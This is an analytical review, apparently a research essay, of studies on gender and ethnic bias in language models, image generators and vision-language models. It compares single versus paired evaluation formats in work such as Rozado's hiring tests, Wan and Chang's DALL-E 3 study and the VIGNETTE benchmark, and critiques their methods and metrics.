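The two formats can be roughly compared by the gap between groups in each. In the yes-or-no questions, the average score for the less desirable role across all 21 stereotypes was 0.85 for people from the marginalized group and 0.59 for others, a gap of 26 points if the scores are shares of yes answers. In the relative test, GPT-4's average ranged from about 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the version. An average of 0.57 means that the marginalized person got the worse role 57% of the time and the other person 43%, a gap of 14 points. At 0.71,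 the gap is 42 points. The yes-or-no gap is near the middle of that range.

The two formats give different results mainly for the desirable role. In the relative test, whoever doesn't get one role gets the other, so the gap between the groups has to be the same for both roles. With yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 could recommend everyone for the desirable role, and the bias in that role vanished. The marginalized group scored 0.97 and the other group 0.93.

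The experiment shows that the format affects how much bias GPT-4 displays, but it doesn't show that including a second person caused the change. The study by Marcuzzi and colleagues has the same problem. The standard test that GPT-4 passed also involved two people, but it allowed the model to decline to choose. When asked whether a Black or a White unemployed person "didn't work hard enough", GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell. It showed almost no stereotyping on this test, which suggests that having to assign the roles, or the harmless appearance of the task, mattered more than the presence of a second person.

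Bai and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which their study did not test. Developers often train models by asking people which of two responses they prefer, and this might have strengthened biases in relative decisions in particular. But those comparisons are between responses, not between the people described in them.

### Newer models, with two groups in both formats

The eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Bai and colleagues added GPT-4o when OpenAI released it in May 2024 and found very little improvement on the word test, but did not repeat the comparison between formats.

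*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the indirect test, the model fills the blanks in a sentence like "___ is good as ___ is bad" with two names from a list of ten, five typical of White people and five typical of Black people. The answer counts as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype, which would happen about 28% of the time if the model chose at random. In the direct test, the model reads a completed sentence that names both groups and rates its agreement on a five-point scale.

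The models showed strong stereotypes when they filled in the blanks and mild ones when they rated the sentences. Both formats involve two groups, so comparison can't explain the difference. A change of task can therefore be enough to make a model look much more biased, which is the alternative explanation for the GPT-4 result.

Zhao and colleagues also found that larger Llama models trained on more data agreed with fewer stereotyped sentences but filled in more blanks stereotypically. Training a model to follow human values reduced its agreement with stereotyped sentences but had little effect on how it filled in blanks. A model's progress on direct questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will choose.

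### The same CVs in pairs and alone

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) is the clearest test of both formats on the same applicants. AI models first wrote 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions covering 70 professions. Each of 22 models then read a job description and two CVs for that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. The model compared the same two CVs again in a new conversation, with the names swapped. Each CV therefore appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's, so a model unaffected by the names would choose women half the time.

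In Rozado's test, all 22 models favoured women, choosing them in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised this to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and used each label equally often for men and women, the difference disappeared, so the names must have caused it.

Rozado also asked the models to rate each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women again scored higher on average, but the standardized difference was only 0.09, which Rozado calls negligible. No single model showed a significant difference. Rozado had expected this, reasoning that biases "may remain hidden" when a model rates one CV and appear when it compares two.

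The models favoured women in all 70 professions, although the lead was too small to be significant for carpenters. This complicates the idea that comparison brings out traditional stereotypes, which would have favoured men in jobs that people associate with men. The models still showed a milder stereotype, favouring women more strongly in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48). They seem to combine a general preference for women with an association between gender and particular jobs.

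As with GPT-4, the formats differed in more than the number of people. The paired question required naming the person better suited to a specific job, while the single question required a numerical rating of professional qualifications. Models may give most competent CVs the same one or two ratings, in which case a slight preference would rarely affect the score but could still decide a close choice.

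Inflation could explain part of the larger gap in the paired choices. If each model had simply chosen the CV it would have rated higher, a standardized difference of 0.09 would have led to the models choosing women roughly 53% of the time. This rough estimate treats ratings as if they varied smoothly, but it suggests that the ratings don't account for all of the bias in the choices. It is unclear whether the extra bias comes from the second candidate, the job description or the coarse scale. A cleaner experiment would ask for ratings from 1 to 10 for the same job and vary only whether the prompt contained one CV or two.

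The order of the CVs mattered more than gender did. Models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 did so significantly more often than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking preferred the second. Rozado swapped the names so that this order effect would not distort the gender result, but an employer who listed applicants alphabetically would give those early in the alphabet an advantage. Having the model score each CV separately avoids the order effect.

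### Promotions and layoffs

Rozado (2026) extended the test beyond hiring in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a later report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Twenty models, including newer ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. The chosen person benefited in half of these, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and lost out in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction.

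| Situation | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Choice benefits the person | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Choice harms the person | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The second row is hard to explain if each model simply gives women a slightly higher latent score, because men should then have been chosen for layoffs about as often as women were chosen for promotions. The models may have two tendencies, one to name the woman whatever the question and another to treat women better. If the first shifted choices by about 2.5 percentage points and the second by about 4, they would add up for promotions and nearly cancel out for layoffs. Different documents for the two kinds of situation could also explain the result.

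Race made little difference in Rozado's study. When the prompts stated each candidate's ethnicity, models chose White candidates slightly less often for benefits, but this difference disappeared when the prompts contained only names. In the test by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for clerical jobs and people with White-sounding names for senior ones. Both studies made models consider two people together, so joint evaluation evidently doesn't always produce the same kind of bias. The tasks were different, though. Rozado supplied the documents and asked which person should be chosen, while Bai and colleagues let the model invent the people and divide two jobs between them.

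Rozado's report recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from models and averaging their decisions over different candidate orders. It also suggests that models are fairer when they assess people individually, though this relies on the earlier CV study because the new one contained only pairs.

### What other résumé studies add

*FAIRE* (2025) also collected both scores and rankings. It measured how résumé scores changed when a name indicated the applicant's gender. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scores for human resources jobs fell by 0.52 for men and 0.34 for women. When the model ranked the résumés, women had an average rank of 1.25 and men 1.75, where 1 is best. If each ranking contained one man and one woman, the woman came first three times out of four.

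The contrast is sharper for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its scores for men and women never differed by more than 0.08, but its average ranks were 1.38 for women and 1.62 for men, equivalent to women coming first about 62% of the time. As in Rozado's result, the apparent bias is larger in the ranking than in the scores, and the result is ambiguous for the same reason.

Language models can also favor women when they score applicants separately. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that higher scores for female applicants are widespread among current models. It also describes a study with the opposite result, in which advertisements for jobs in male-dominated fields emphasized leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered language in its assessments of candidates. The wording of an advertisement might therefore affect the direction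 of the bias as much as the number of candidates does. Rozado describes a 2024 audit by Louis Lippens in which ChatGPT rated CVs and discriminated more by ethnicity than by gender. The gender bias appeared mainly in jobs unusual for the applicant's sex.

In a "paired" résumé study, the model doesn't necessarily compare two people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, uses 48,048 pairs of men's and women's profiles, matched on education, work history and age so that only the names differ. Matching lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the names, even if the model never sees both profiles at once.

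Some studies change more than the name on a résumé. One résumé in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) signals a White man with "Mr." and "he/him", but also calls him "strong" and an "experienced business leader". A recruiter could reasonably treat some of these words as evidence of ability, so a model that prefers this version to one with other adjectives may be responding to the description rather than to the man's gender or race.

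*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a way to separate joint evaluation from forced choice. A model compares two résumés and can either pick one or decline to choose. When one candidate is better qualified, picking the other or declining is an error. When the two are equally qualified, the model should decline, and the study measures how often it does. The study then removes the option to decline and checks whether the model picks each group about half the time. If a model declines to choose between equal candidates when it can, but favours one group when it can't, being forced to choose produced the visible bias. If it favours the same group in both conditions, forced choice can't be the whole explanation.

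### What model judges can tell us

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grading model can score each answer separately (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). Hiring uses the same two formats, but researchers have compared the two formats more often on text than on people.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that pairwise judgements match human preferences better than separate scores do. This fits the idea of evaluability, since picking the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether one deserves a 7 or an 8.

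Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research that found pairwise judges more biased towards superficial features such as length and tone, and sensitive to the order of the answers. A pairwise judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Under the revelation and inflation readings, each candidate has a fixed latent score. Fixed scores alone can't produce circular preferences, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, A must also score above C. A circle therefore means either that the judge's answers are partly random or that a candidate's score depends on the rival. The second possibility would support the creation reading, but researchers would have to repeat each comparison many times to tell it from chance.

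Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, also mean that a model can't rank candidates by comparing only some of the pairs. An employer with 100 applicants would need 100 scores to rate them separately, but 4,950 comparisons to judge every pair, or 9,900 to judge each pair in both orders.

*J1* (2025) compared the two formats directly by training pairwise and pointwise judge models. Even after training to reduce order effects, the best pairwise judge gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20% of pairs when the answers were swapped. The pointwise judge scored one answer at a time, so order couldn't affect its verdicts, but it sometimes gave both answers the same score, in as few as 9% of pairs. It did better than the pairwise judge on a measure that requires a correct verdict in both orders.

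The finding about order clearly applies to judging people too, since Rozado found the same thing with CVs. The finding about ties applies differently, because a tie is a mistake when one answer is better but correct when two applicants are equally qualified. A pointwise judge's tendency to give equal scores could then be an advantage, provided the employer doesn't break the tie by asking the model to choose.

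It is less certain that a model swayed by the length and tone of answers will also be swayed by people's names. A judge should ignore all these features, and they may stand out in a pair because they are among the few obvious differences. But developers train models to avoid discrimination by gender and race, and rarely make a comparable effort to stop them favouring long answers. Agreement with human preferences is also less of an advantage in hiring than in grading, because if human recruiters favour one group, a model that matches their choices more closely will do the same.

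## Do image generators stereotype more when they draw two people?

If a prompt says only "a carpenter", an image generator has to give the carpenter a gender, and researchers can count how often it draws a man. This differs from the hiring tests on language models, where the prompt gave the candidates' genders and the model chose whom to hire. Comparison would intensify the stereotype if the generator drew the carpenter as a man more often when the picture included a second person.

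*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) introduced the Paired Stereotype Test to check this. Each picture in the test had two people, one in a job that people associate with men and the other in a job that people associate with women. Raj and colleagues later borrowed the design for *VIGNETTE*.

### A carpenter on the left, a nurse on the right

Wan and Chang tested DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. They asked it for pictures of one person, such as a carpenter, and of two people, such as a carpenter on the left and a nurse on the right. They also tried Stable Diffusion 2, but it usually failed to draw both people.

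The paired-image test used 20 male-typed jobs, including sheriff, farmer and CEO, and 20 female-typed jobs, including librarian, secretary and hairdresser. Every male-typed job appeared with every female-typed job in both left-right orders, which made 800 pictures. For the single-person baseline, DALL-E 3 drew each job three times, which made 120 pictures.

Wan and Chang also tested power within organisations. They took 36 of the occupations and gave each a senior role, such as manager, and a junior one, such as intern. DALL-E 3 drew the two together three times in each order, producing 216 pictures.

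Three annotators labeled each person's appearance as masculine or feminine. They agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Wan and Chang had hoped to automate this step with BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP's answers agreed well with the annotators' labels on single-person pictures (0.90) but hardly at all on pairs (0.06), where the questions were about the person on the left or the right.

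The Stereotype Score gives a person +1 if their apparent gender fits the stereotype of their job and −1 if it doesn't. The average, multiplied by 100, runs from −100 to 100. The share of people who fit the stereotype, *p*, is easier to picture:

*p* = (1 + score/100) / 2

A score of 0 therefore means that half the people fit the stereotype, and a score of 50 means that three-quarters do.

### More men in male-typed jobs

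| | Score, one person | Score, two people | Share who fit the stereotype, one person | Share who fit the stereotype, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed jobs | −30.00 | 49.74 | 35% | 75% |
| Female-typed jobs | 50.00 | 45.00 | 75% | 72.5% |
| All jobs | 10.00 | 47.38 | 55% | 74% |

All of the increase comes from the male-typed jobs. DALL-E 3 drew men in 35% of these jobs when it drew one person and in 75% when it drew two. The female-typed jobs became slightly less stereotyped.

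The share of women DALL-E 3 drew helps explain this lopsided result. In single-person pictures, it drew women for 65% of the male-typed jobs and 75% of the female-typed ones, so it favoured women almost regardless of the job. In pairs, it drew women for 25% and 72.5%. The general preference for women disappeared, and the gap between the two kinds of job grew from 10 percentage points to 47.5. Both changes increased the share of men in male-typed jobs, but they nearly cancelled out in female-typed jobs.

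Whether 47 is a high score depends on the standard. Wan and Chang consider a model fair if it is equally likely to draw a man or a woman in any job, and by that standard the paired pictures are heavily biased. But in the American labour statistics they cite, women hold on average about 26% of the male-typed jobs and 76% of the female-typed ones, so the real workforce would score about 50. The paired pictures roughly matched that score, while the single-person pictures were much less divided by gender than the real workforce.

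The power test produced a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The overall score rose from 4.62 to 18.98. Men's share of the senior roles rose from 36% to 60%, while women's share of the junior roles fell from 69% to 59%. Each overall score comes from 216 pictures, so its margin of error is roughly 13 points if the pictures are independent. The 14-point increase could be due to chance, but the 37-point increase for occupations is too large for that.

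### One of each

DALL-E 3 may simply tend to draw one man and one woman when a prompt asks for two people. The genders of the two people would then depend on each other, so if the nurse were a woman, the carpenter would usually be a man.

The detailed results of the power test suggest that almost every picture showed one man and one woman. In such a picture, either both people fit the stereotype or neither does, so if all of an occupation's pictures were like this, its senior and junior roles would get the same score. The two scores are identical in 29 of the 36 occupations. If DALL-E 3 had chosen each person's gender independently, the scores would have matched in only about a quarter of the occupations. In the other seven, the scores differ by the smallest possible amount, so as few as seven of the 216 pictures may have shown two men or two women.

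This habit could raise the score without any change in how strongly the model links jobs with gender. Suppose DALL-E 3 chose the gender of a male-typed worker and a female-typed worker separately, with the same probabilities as in the single-person pictures:

| Male-typed job | Female-typed job | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 0.35 × 0.75 = 26% |
| Woman | Man | 0.65 × 0.25 = 16% |
| Woman | Woman | 0.65 × 0.75 = 49% |
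| Man | Man | 0.35 × 0.25 = 9% |

If pictures of two women or two men are excluded, the stereotypical arrangement makes up 62% of the rest, a score of about 24. The tendency to draw one woman and one man would then account for 14 of the 37 points.

The small baseline sample could account for the rest. The single-person score of 10 has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Wan and Chang's three rounds of single-person pictures scored 20, −5 and 15. DALL-E 3 drew 21 men in the 60 pictures of male-typed jobs and 45 women in the 60 pictures of female-typed jobs. If it had drawn three or four more men in the first set and three or four more women in the second, the same calculation would give a paired score of about 45 to 52, a range that includes the actual result. The calculation assumes that nearly all the pictures in the occupation test had one man and one woman, as in the power test.

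Scores for individual jobs are even less reliable, because the single-person test has only three pictures per job, which allows only four possible scores. Writers scored 100 alone and 5 in pairs, and construction workers scored −100 alone and 70 in pairs, but these changes don't mean much with so few single-person pictures.

The test also didn't pair similar jobs, such as carpenter and mechanic. Such pairs could have shown whether DALL-E 3 is more likely to draw a carpenter as a man when any second person is in the image, or only when that person has a female-typed job.

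### What happened to the prompt?

The answer may depend partly on the language model between the user and the image generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrites a user's request and adds detail before DALL-E 3 receives it. In early trials, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to ask for more diverse people.

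The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that one instruction was to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way" in areas such as professions. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a similar instruction to state each person's descent and gender. The thread is about the API, so OpenAI evidently rewrote prompts there as well as in ChatGPT.

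Such instructions could counter a stereotype in pictures of one person but fail in pictures of two. To vary its pictures of carpenters, ChatGPT has to specify a woman some of the time. But a picture of a carpenter and a nurse already looks diverse if it has one man and one woman, whichever is the nurse. ChatGPT would then assign the jobs, and in the tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to assign roles to men and women stereotypically. The paired score might therefore measure a language model's stereotypes more than the image generator's.

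This is a guess, because Wan and Chang treated DALL-E 3 as a black box and we can't tell from their scores which model chose the genders. But it fits both the weak stereotypes in single-person pictures and the tendency to draw one man and one woman in pairs. If it is right, the stereotype was already there and the rewriting hid it when there was only one person, which is the revelation reading.

Adding a second person can also have the opposite effect and make the two people more alike. OpenAI gives the example of a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, DALL-E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too, even though it didn't mention her ethnicity. Describing the guitarist as African didn't have this effect.

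*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) calls this blending of features "semantic leakage" and presents Wan and Chang's result as a consequence of it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the power test, because leakage should produce pairs of the same gender and the test produced hardly any.

### Asking for fairness

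Wan and Chang tried to reduce the bias by adding a clause to the prompt saying that people of any gender can do either job. For occupations, they tested this only on the five most stereotyped jobs of each type. The score fell from 92 to 26, which means the share of people who fitted the stereotype dropped from 96% to 63%. Jobs picked for their extreme scores would probably have scored a little lower if tested again anyway, but that can't explain such a large fall.

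The same clause lowered the power score from 18.98 to −11.12, and Wan and Chang conclude that it overcorrected. In those pictures, 44% of people fitted the stereotype, so women were slightly more likely than men to have the senior role. Even with all 216 pictures, a score of −11 could differ from zero by chance, so the overcorrection is uncertain.

A later version of the paper adds another method, FairCritic. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön group it with approaches that rewrite the prompt and apply one correction to the whole scene. They argue that correcting everyone the same way can't make the people in a picture differ from each other, and their experiments support this. One such method almost eliminated the overall racial imbalance in pictures by FLUX.1-Dev, a 2024 generator, but it did so by making the people in each picture more alike.

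Their alternative treats each person separately. Generators like FLUX turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. At step 4 of 21, the method uses the model's internal activity to work out where each person will be. Over the next six steps, it nudges each of those areas towards a randomly chosen gender and ethnicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, diversity within pictures rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for FLUX and from 0.55 to 0.83 for another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

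Gender remained unbalanced. With FLUX, the more common gender's share of all faces fell only from about 80% to 75%, and with Stable Diffusion from 68% to 62%. The method also ignores what the user wants, so it would change some of the people in a picture of "four male doctors". The benchmark used groups of people in the same job, so we don't know how well the method would work on a carpenter and a nurse.

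### Does the gap persist in newer generators?

OpenAI has since released GPT Image 1 and GPT Image 2, and the newer generators already stereotype strongly when they draw one person. For *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 models, including GPT Image 1, for pictures of one person at work. They drew men 93.0% of the time for male-typed jobs and 22.5% of the time for female-typed ones. That is a score of about 70 on Wan and Chang's scale, far above DALL-E 3's score for pairs. The jobs were different, so the comparison is rough, but these models have much less room to become more stereotyped when a second person appears.

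Some image generators show almost no gender variety within an occupation. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 98 men in 100 pictures of a surgeon and no men in 100 pictures of a nurse. Bias also doesn't fall steadily with each release. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly receded in version 3.

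Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, looked at pictures of both individuals and groups. They took 25 prompts from university course materials and had GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 draw each one ten times. Adding up their counts across all topics gives these shares:

| | Men | Women | Gender unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
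| GPT Image 2, one person | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT Image 2, several people | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Imagen 4, one person | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Imagen 4, several people | 64% | 20% | 16% |

GPT Image 2 drew very few women when it drew one person, but almost as many women as men in groups. DALL-E 3 did the opposite, drawing more men when a second person was added. Entezami and colleagues describe Imagen 4 as more balanced in groups too, but most of the drop in men's share was offset by a rise in people whose gender the annotators couldn't determine.

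The prompts could explain some of the difference. A typical single-person prompt asked for an engineer debugging a project, while a group prompt asked for a team at a software company. In the few pictures where GPT Image 2 drew several people for a prompt about individual programming, it drew eight men, four people of unclear gender and no women. The topic may therefore matter as much as the number of people. The group prompts also didn't give people contrasting jobs, so a gender-balanced group could still show a man leading and a woman taking notes.

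Generators have trouble putting people in unexpected roles, even when the prompt specifies the roles. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that models asked for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse, because that arrangement is more common. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives a human example, in which a request for a boy feeding a woman produces a woman feeding a boy. Such errors need at least two participants, so single-person tests can't detect them. The errors show a bias toward familiar scenes, but not that the second person strengthened the stereotype.

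None of these newer studies tests the same contrasting jobs both alone and in pairs, so it is unknown whether the gap Wan and Chang found persists. GPT Image 2 would be a good model to test. If it still draws most lone software engineers as men, but draws pairs as one man and one woman, its pairs could include many more women and still show nearly all the engineers as men.

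## What does VIGNETTE find when models see two people side by side?

*VIGNETTE* tests vision-language models, which judge people in pictures they receive rather than generating the pictures. Raj and colleagues made more than 30 million pictures of two people and asked three fairly small models, LLaVA 1.6, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, questions such as who is struggling and whom to hire. The final version, published in July 2026 at a leading computational linguistics conference, describes "subtle, multifaceted, and surprising" stereotypes. The models judged some groups differently depending on who was next to them, but they never judged anyone pictured alone.

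### Two pictures in one

The test covers 167 identities in eight categories: ability, age, gender, nationality, physical traits, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They range from "Korean" and "Sikh" to "bald", "plumber" and "mafia". Raj and colleagues wanted only identities that a picture can show, so human annotators and GPT-4o each labeled every candidate as visible, not visible or ambiguous. However, the researchers kept an identity if both labeled it ambiguous.

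The researchers also chose 75 activities, such as cooking, programming, babysitting and playing chess. The image generator FLUX then drew each identity doing each activity, once as a man and, in nearly all cases, once as a woman. This produced about 24,700 pictures of individuals.

Raj and colleagues first tried to generate both people in one scene, but the generators often got their features or activities wrong. They therefore joined finished pictures side by side and blurred the seam. Their counts give these totals:

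| What differs between the two people | Example | Composite images | Composites with a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A man and a woman, both programming | 407,625 | 75 |
| Activity | A man cooking and a man programming | 912,975 | 0 |
| Both | A woman cooking and a man programming | 30,164,250 | 5,550 |

The total is so large because the same pictures are reused in many combinations. There is only one picture of a Korean woman cooking, and it appears in every composite that includes one, so if she happens to look tired, she will look tired in all of them.

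Raj and colleagues cite Wan and Chang to justify using composites instead of multi-image prompts, but that study tested image generators, not models given several images. Other research supports the concern that models handle separate images badly. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) found that vision-language models often fail to combine information across images. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (2025), putting everything into one image raised models' scores by 42.3% on average. But composites don't help every model. LLaVA-Interleave, which was built to handle several images, scored 17.6% lower with the single image.

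Another weakness of composites is that the model has to work out which person is which, and BLIP failed to do this in Wan and Chang's study.

### Facts, perceptions, traits and decisions

The questions fall into four kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | What the composite shows |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What is the woman doing? | Two people in the same or different activities |
| Perception | Who is better at cooking? | Two people in the same activity |
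| Traits | Who among the two is trustworthy? | Two portraits with no activity |
| Decisions | Who should I hire as a cook? | Two people in the same activity |

Perception questions also cover who is having difficulty, who enjoys the activity and who hates it. In pictures where only the activity differs, the model chooses between activities instead, for example by judging whether a man is better at cooking or programming.

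The factual questions test whether a model can interpret the picture correctly. LLaVA did best and DeepSeek worst. The models often failed to recognise activities such as plumbing, praying and farming, and made more mistakes about some identities, including Sikhs, Germans and people with glasses. A choice between two plumbers that looks biased is weaker evidence of bias if the model can't recognise that they are plumbing.

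For trait questions, Raj and colleagues calculate a polarity score, which is how often a model picks a group for a favourable word minus how often it picks the group for the opposite. Christians scored −27 for "honest" against "dishonest", while members of the mafia scored +31. The Christian score is less dramatic than it looks because it probably comes from only 22 comparisons. Almost all of the published scores for Christians are multiples of 1/22, as we would expect if a Christian man and a Christian woman were each paired once with each of the 11 other religious groups. A score of −27 would then mean that the model picked Christians as dishonest six more times than as honest.

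### Selection frequency and PairComp

The main measure is selection frequency, which Raj and colleagues calculate for each activity and then average. This average can hide a stereotype. If a model always selected women as cooks and men as programmers, women and men would each average 50% over the two jobs.

A second measure, the log-odds ratio, can detect such a pattern because it compares one activity with all the others. Suppose a model picks an identity in 9 of 10 cooking composites and in 50 of 100 others. Adding 1 to each count, which avoids division by zero, gives odds of 10 to 2 for cooking and 51 to 51 for the rest. The ratio of these odds is 5, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.6. A score of 0 would mean the model chose the identity as readily for cooking as for anything else.

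PairComp measures how much a partner matters:

PairComp(A, B) = how often the model selects A when B is the partner − how often it selects A with any other partner

For example, if a model labels a Vietnamese person as struggling in 70% of pairs with an American and in 50% of pairs with anyone else, PairComp is +20 percentage points. The 50% baseline comes from other pairs, not from pictures of the Vietnamese person alone, so PairComp can't measure a comparison effect.

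The score is also easy to misread. Raj and colleagues write that a negative score means the model selects B more often than A, but this doesn't follow from the formula. A model could select A in 60% of pairs with B and 75% of pairs with others, which gives a score of −15 even though it still prefers A to B. A score of zero doesn't rule out bias either, though they treat it as a sign of no bias. If a model said the Vietnamese person was struggling in 90% of pairs, whoever was beside them, every PairComp score for Vietnamese people would be zero despite the severe bias.

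### Who struggles beside whom?

The models tended to say that old, disabled, Middle Eastern, Indian and Native American people, among other groups, were struggling. They rarely said this of athletic or healthy people, and they selected Americans and British people less than expected. The pattern doesn't always follow social status, because the models also tended to say that Italians, police officers and handsome people were struggling.

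Models were more likely to say that Vietnamese, Indian and Native American people were struggling when the person beside them was Western. They also said this more often of Sikhs, Muslims and Jains beside Christians or Jews, and of bald or underweight people beside attractive ones. Raj and colleagues conclude that the bias reflects "relative social status".

VIGNETTE also stresses that Western people did not seem to struggle more when shown next to people of other nationalities. Part of this asymmetry comes from the question, because a model that has to name one person and usually names the Vietnamese one can't also usually name the American.

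Some of the effects may also be reasonable guesses. Models were more likely to say that children were struggling when the other person was older, and that blind people were struggling when the other person wore glasses. A child probably does find driving or welding harder than an adult. Raj and colleagues accept this point for teenagers and adults giving presentations. The nationality results are better evidence of stereotyping, since being Vietnamese doesn't make someone worse at gardening.

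FLUX may have contributed to those results, for instance by drawing people from some countries with older tools or more strained faces. Averaging over 75 activities should cancel out random quirks in single pictures, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias in how FLUX draws a nationality. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate FLUX's biases from those of the models they tested.

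### Judged incapable, but hired anyway

The models' decisions often conflicted with their other answers:

| Group | Perceptions or traits | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Handsome and attractive people | Low scores for competence | Chosen often |
| Indonesian and Asian people | Often seen as struggling | Chosen often |
| Black, Moroccan and Nepali people | Strongly stereotyped | Chosen often |
| German and Greek people | Seen as capable | Seldom chosen |
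| College students and adolescents | Seen favourably | Seldom chosen |

Other groups, including old people and people with glasses, did badly throughout. Raj and colleagues conclude that a model's stereotypes don't reliably predict its decisions, so researchers need to test both.

The conflicts could have simpler causes. Trait questions use portraits, while hiring questions use pictures of people at work. A model could judge a handsome man incompetent from his portrait and skilful from a picture of him in his kitchen without being inconsistent. The models may also have learned to avoid discrimination in hiring without losing the underlying association. That would fit the results for Black, Moroccan and Nepali people, but not those for Germans or handsome people.

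The written results are also inconsistent about at least one group, Sikhs. One passage says that models select them more often in decisions, and another lists them among the identities that models rarely choose.

### Only 75 direct comparisons of men and women

*VIGNETTE* shows much less about gender than its size suggests. Outside the gender category, the two people in a composite always have the same gender, so a Black man is never paired with a White woman. Only 5,625 of the 31.5 million composites show a man and a woman. The hiring questions require both people to be doing the same thing, which is the case in only 75 of those 5,625.

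This leaves one composite per activity. *VIGNETTE* therefore tests whether a model prefers a man or a woman as a cook using only one picture of a man cooking and one of a woman cooking. If the model picks the man, the reason could be his gender, his apron or his cleaner kitchen, and there is no second pair to check. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* largely avoids this problem by editing the face in a single photograph and keeping the clothes and background the same.

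Position could also affect the results. The counts match one composite for each pair, which implies that there were no mirror-image copies. A model that tended to choose the person on the left would then seem to prefer whichever gender appeared there more often. Wan and Chang used both orders in their test of DALL-E 3.

Combining the 75 activities would help only a little. If a model answered one hiring question per composite, it would have to choose the same gender about 47 times out of 75 before we could rule out chance at the usual threshold. Human annotators also could not reliably tell which person was the man and which was the woman in 22 of the 75 composites. Raj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the identities are distinguishable, based on a wider check in which annotators could tell the two people apart in 79% of 1,200 composites.

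PairComp can't be calculated for gender. The formula compares a woman's results beside a man with her results beside other partners, but the gender category has only two identities, so she has no other partners.

The written results list favoured and disfavoured nationalities, religions and body types, but give no such finding for men and women. The closest is a case study of one composite image, which shows a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens and is paired with the question of whom to hire as a chef. Raj and colleagues examined the model's attention, internal weights that indicate which parts of the input affect its processing. One attention map showed little difference between the two people, while another showed more attention to the man's face and body. The researchers take this as a sign that the model associates chefs with men.

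A single picture can't establish that. The model might have attended more to the man because he was larger, better lit or closer to the stove. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis with many pairs and with the two people's positions swapped.

### Names, wording and the number of answers

The answer options name the groups, so a model choosing between a Muslim and a Christian cook could stereotype from those labels alone. When Raj and colleagues tested Llama without pictures, it still preferred some groups to others. Adding the pictures made it choose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often and Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese people less often. Both the labels and the pictures therefore seem to affect its choices.

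In another check, the researchers replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person". Many groups' selection frequencies barely changed, but several shifted a lot or reversed. The names may have caused those groups' original results, or the models may have confused left and right. Raj and colleagues say the shifts "reinforce" their findings. Disparities did remain in both versions, but if a group's result reversed, it depends on how the options are worded.

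The researchers also rephrased the questions in two ways and gave all three versions to Llama. Its three answers agreed 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the question. Some of the disagreement may be random, because they used a setting that makes a model's answers to the same question vary. *DeepBias* criticises benchmarks of this kind for relying on a model's first response to a fixed question.

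It is also unclear how many answers the models could choose from. The main text of *VIGNETTE* gives two options for perception questions, one for each person, but the appendix adds "both" and "none". The rephrasing check suggests that at least some tests included the extra options, because Llama gave three different answers in 7% to 12% of cases, which is impossible with only two options.

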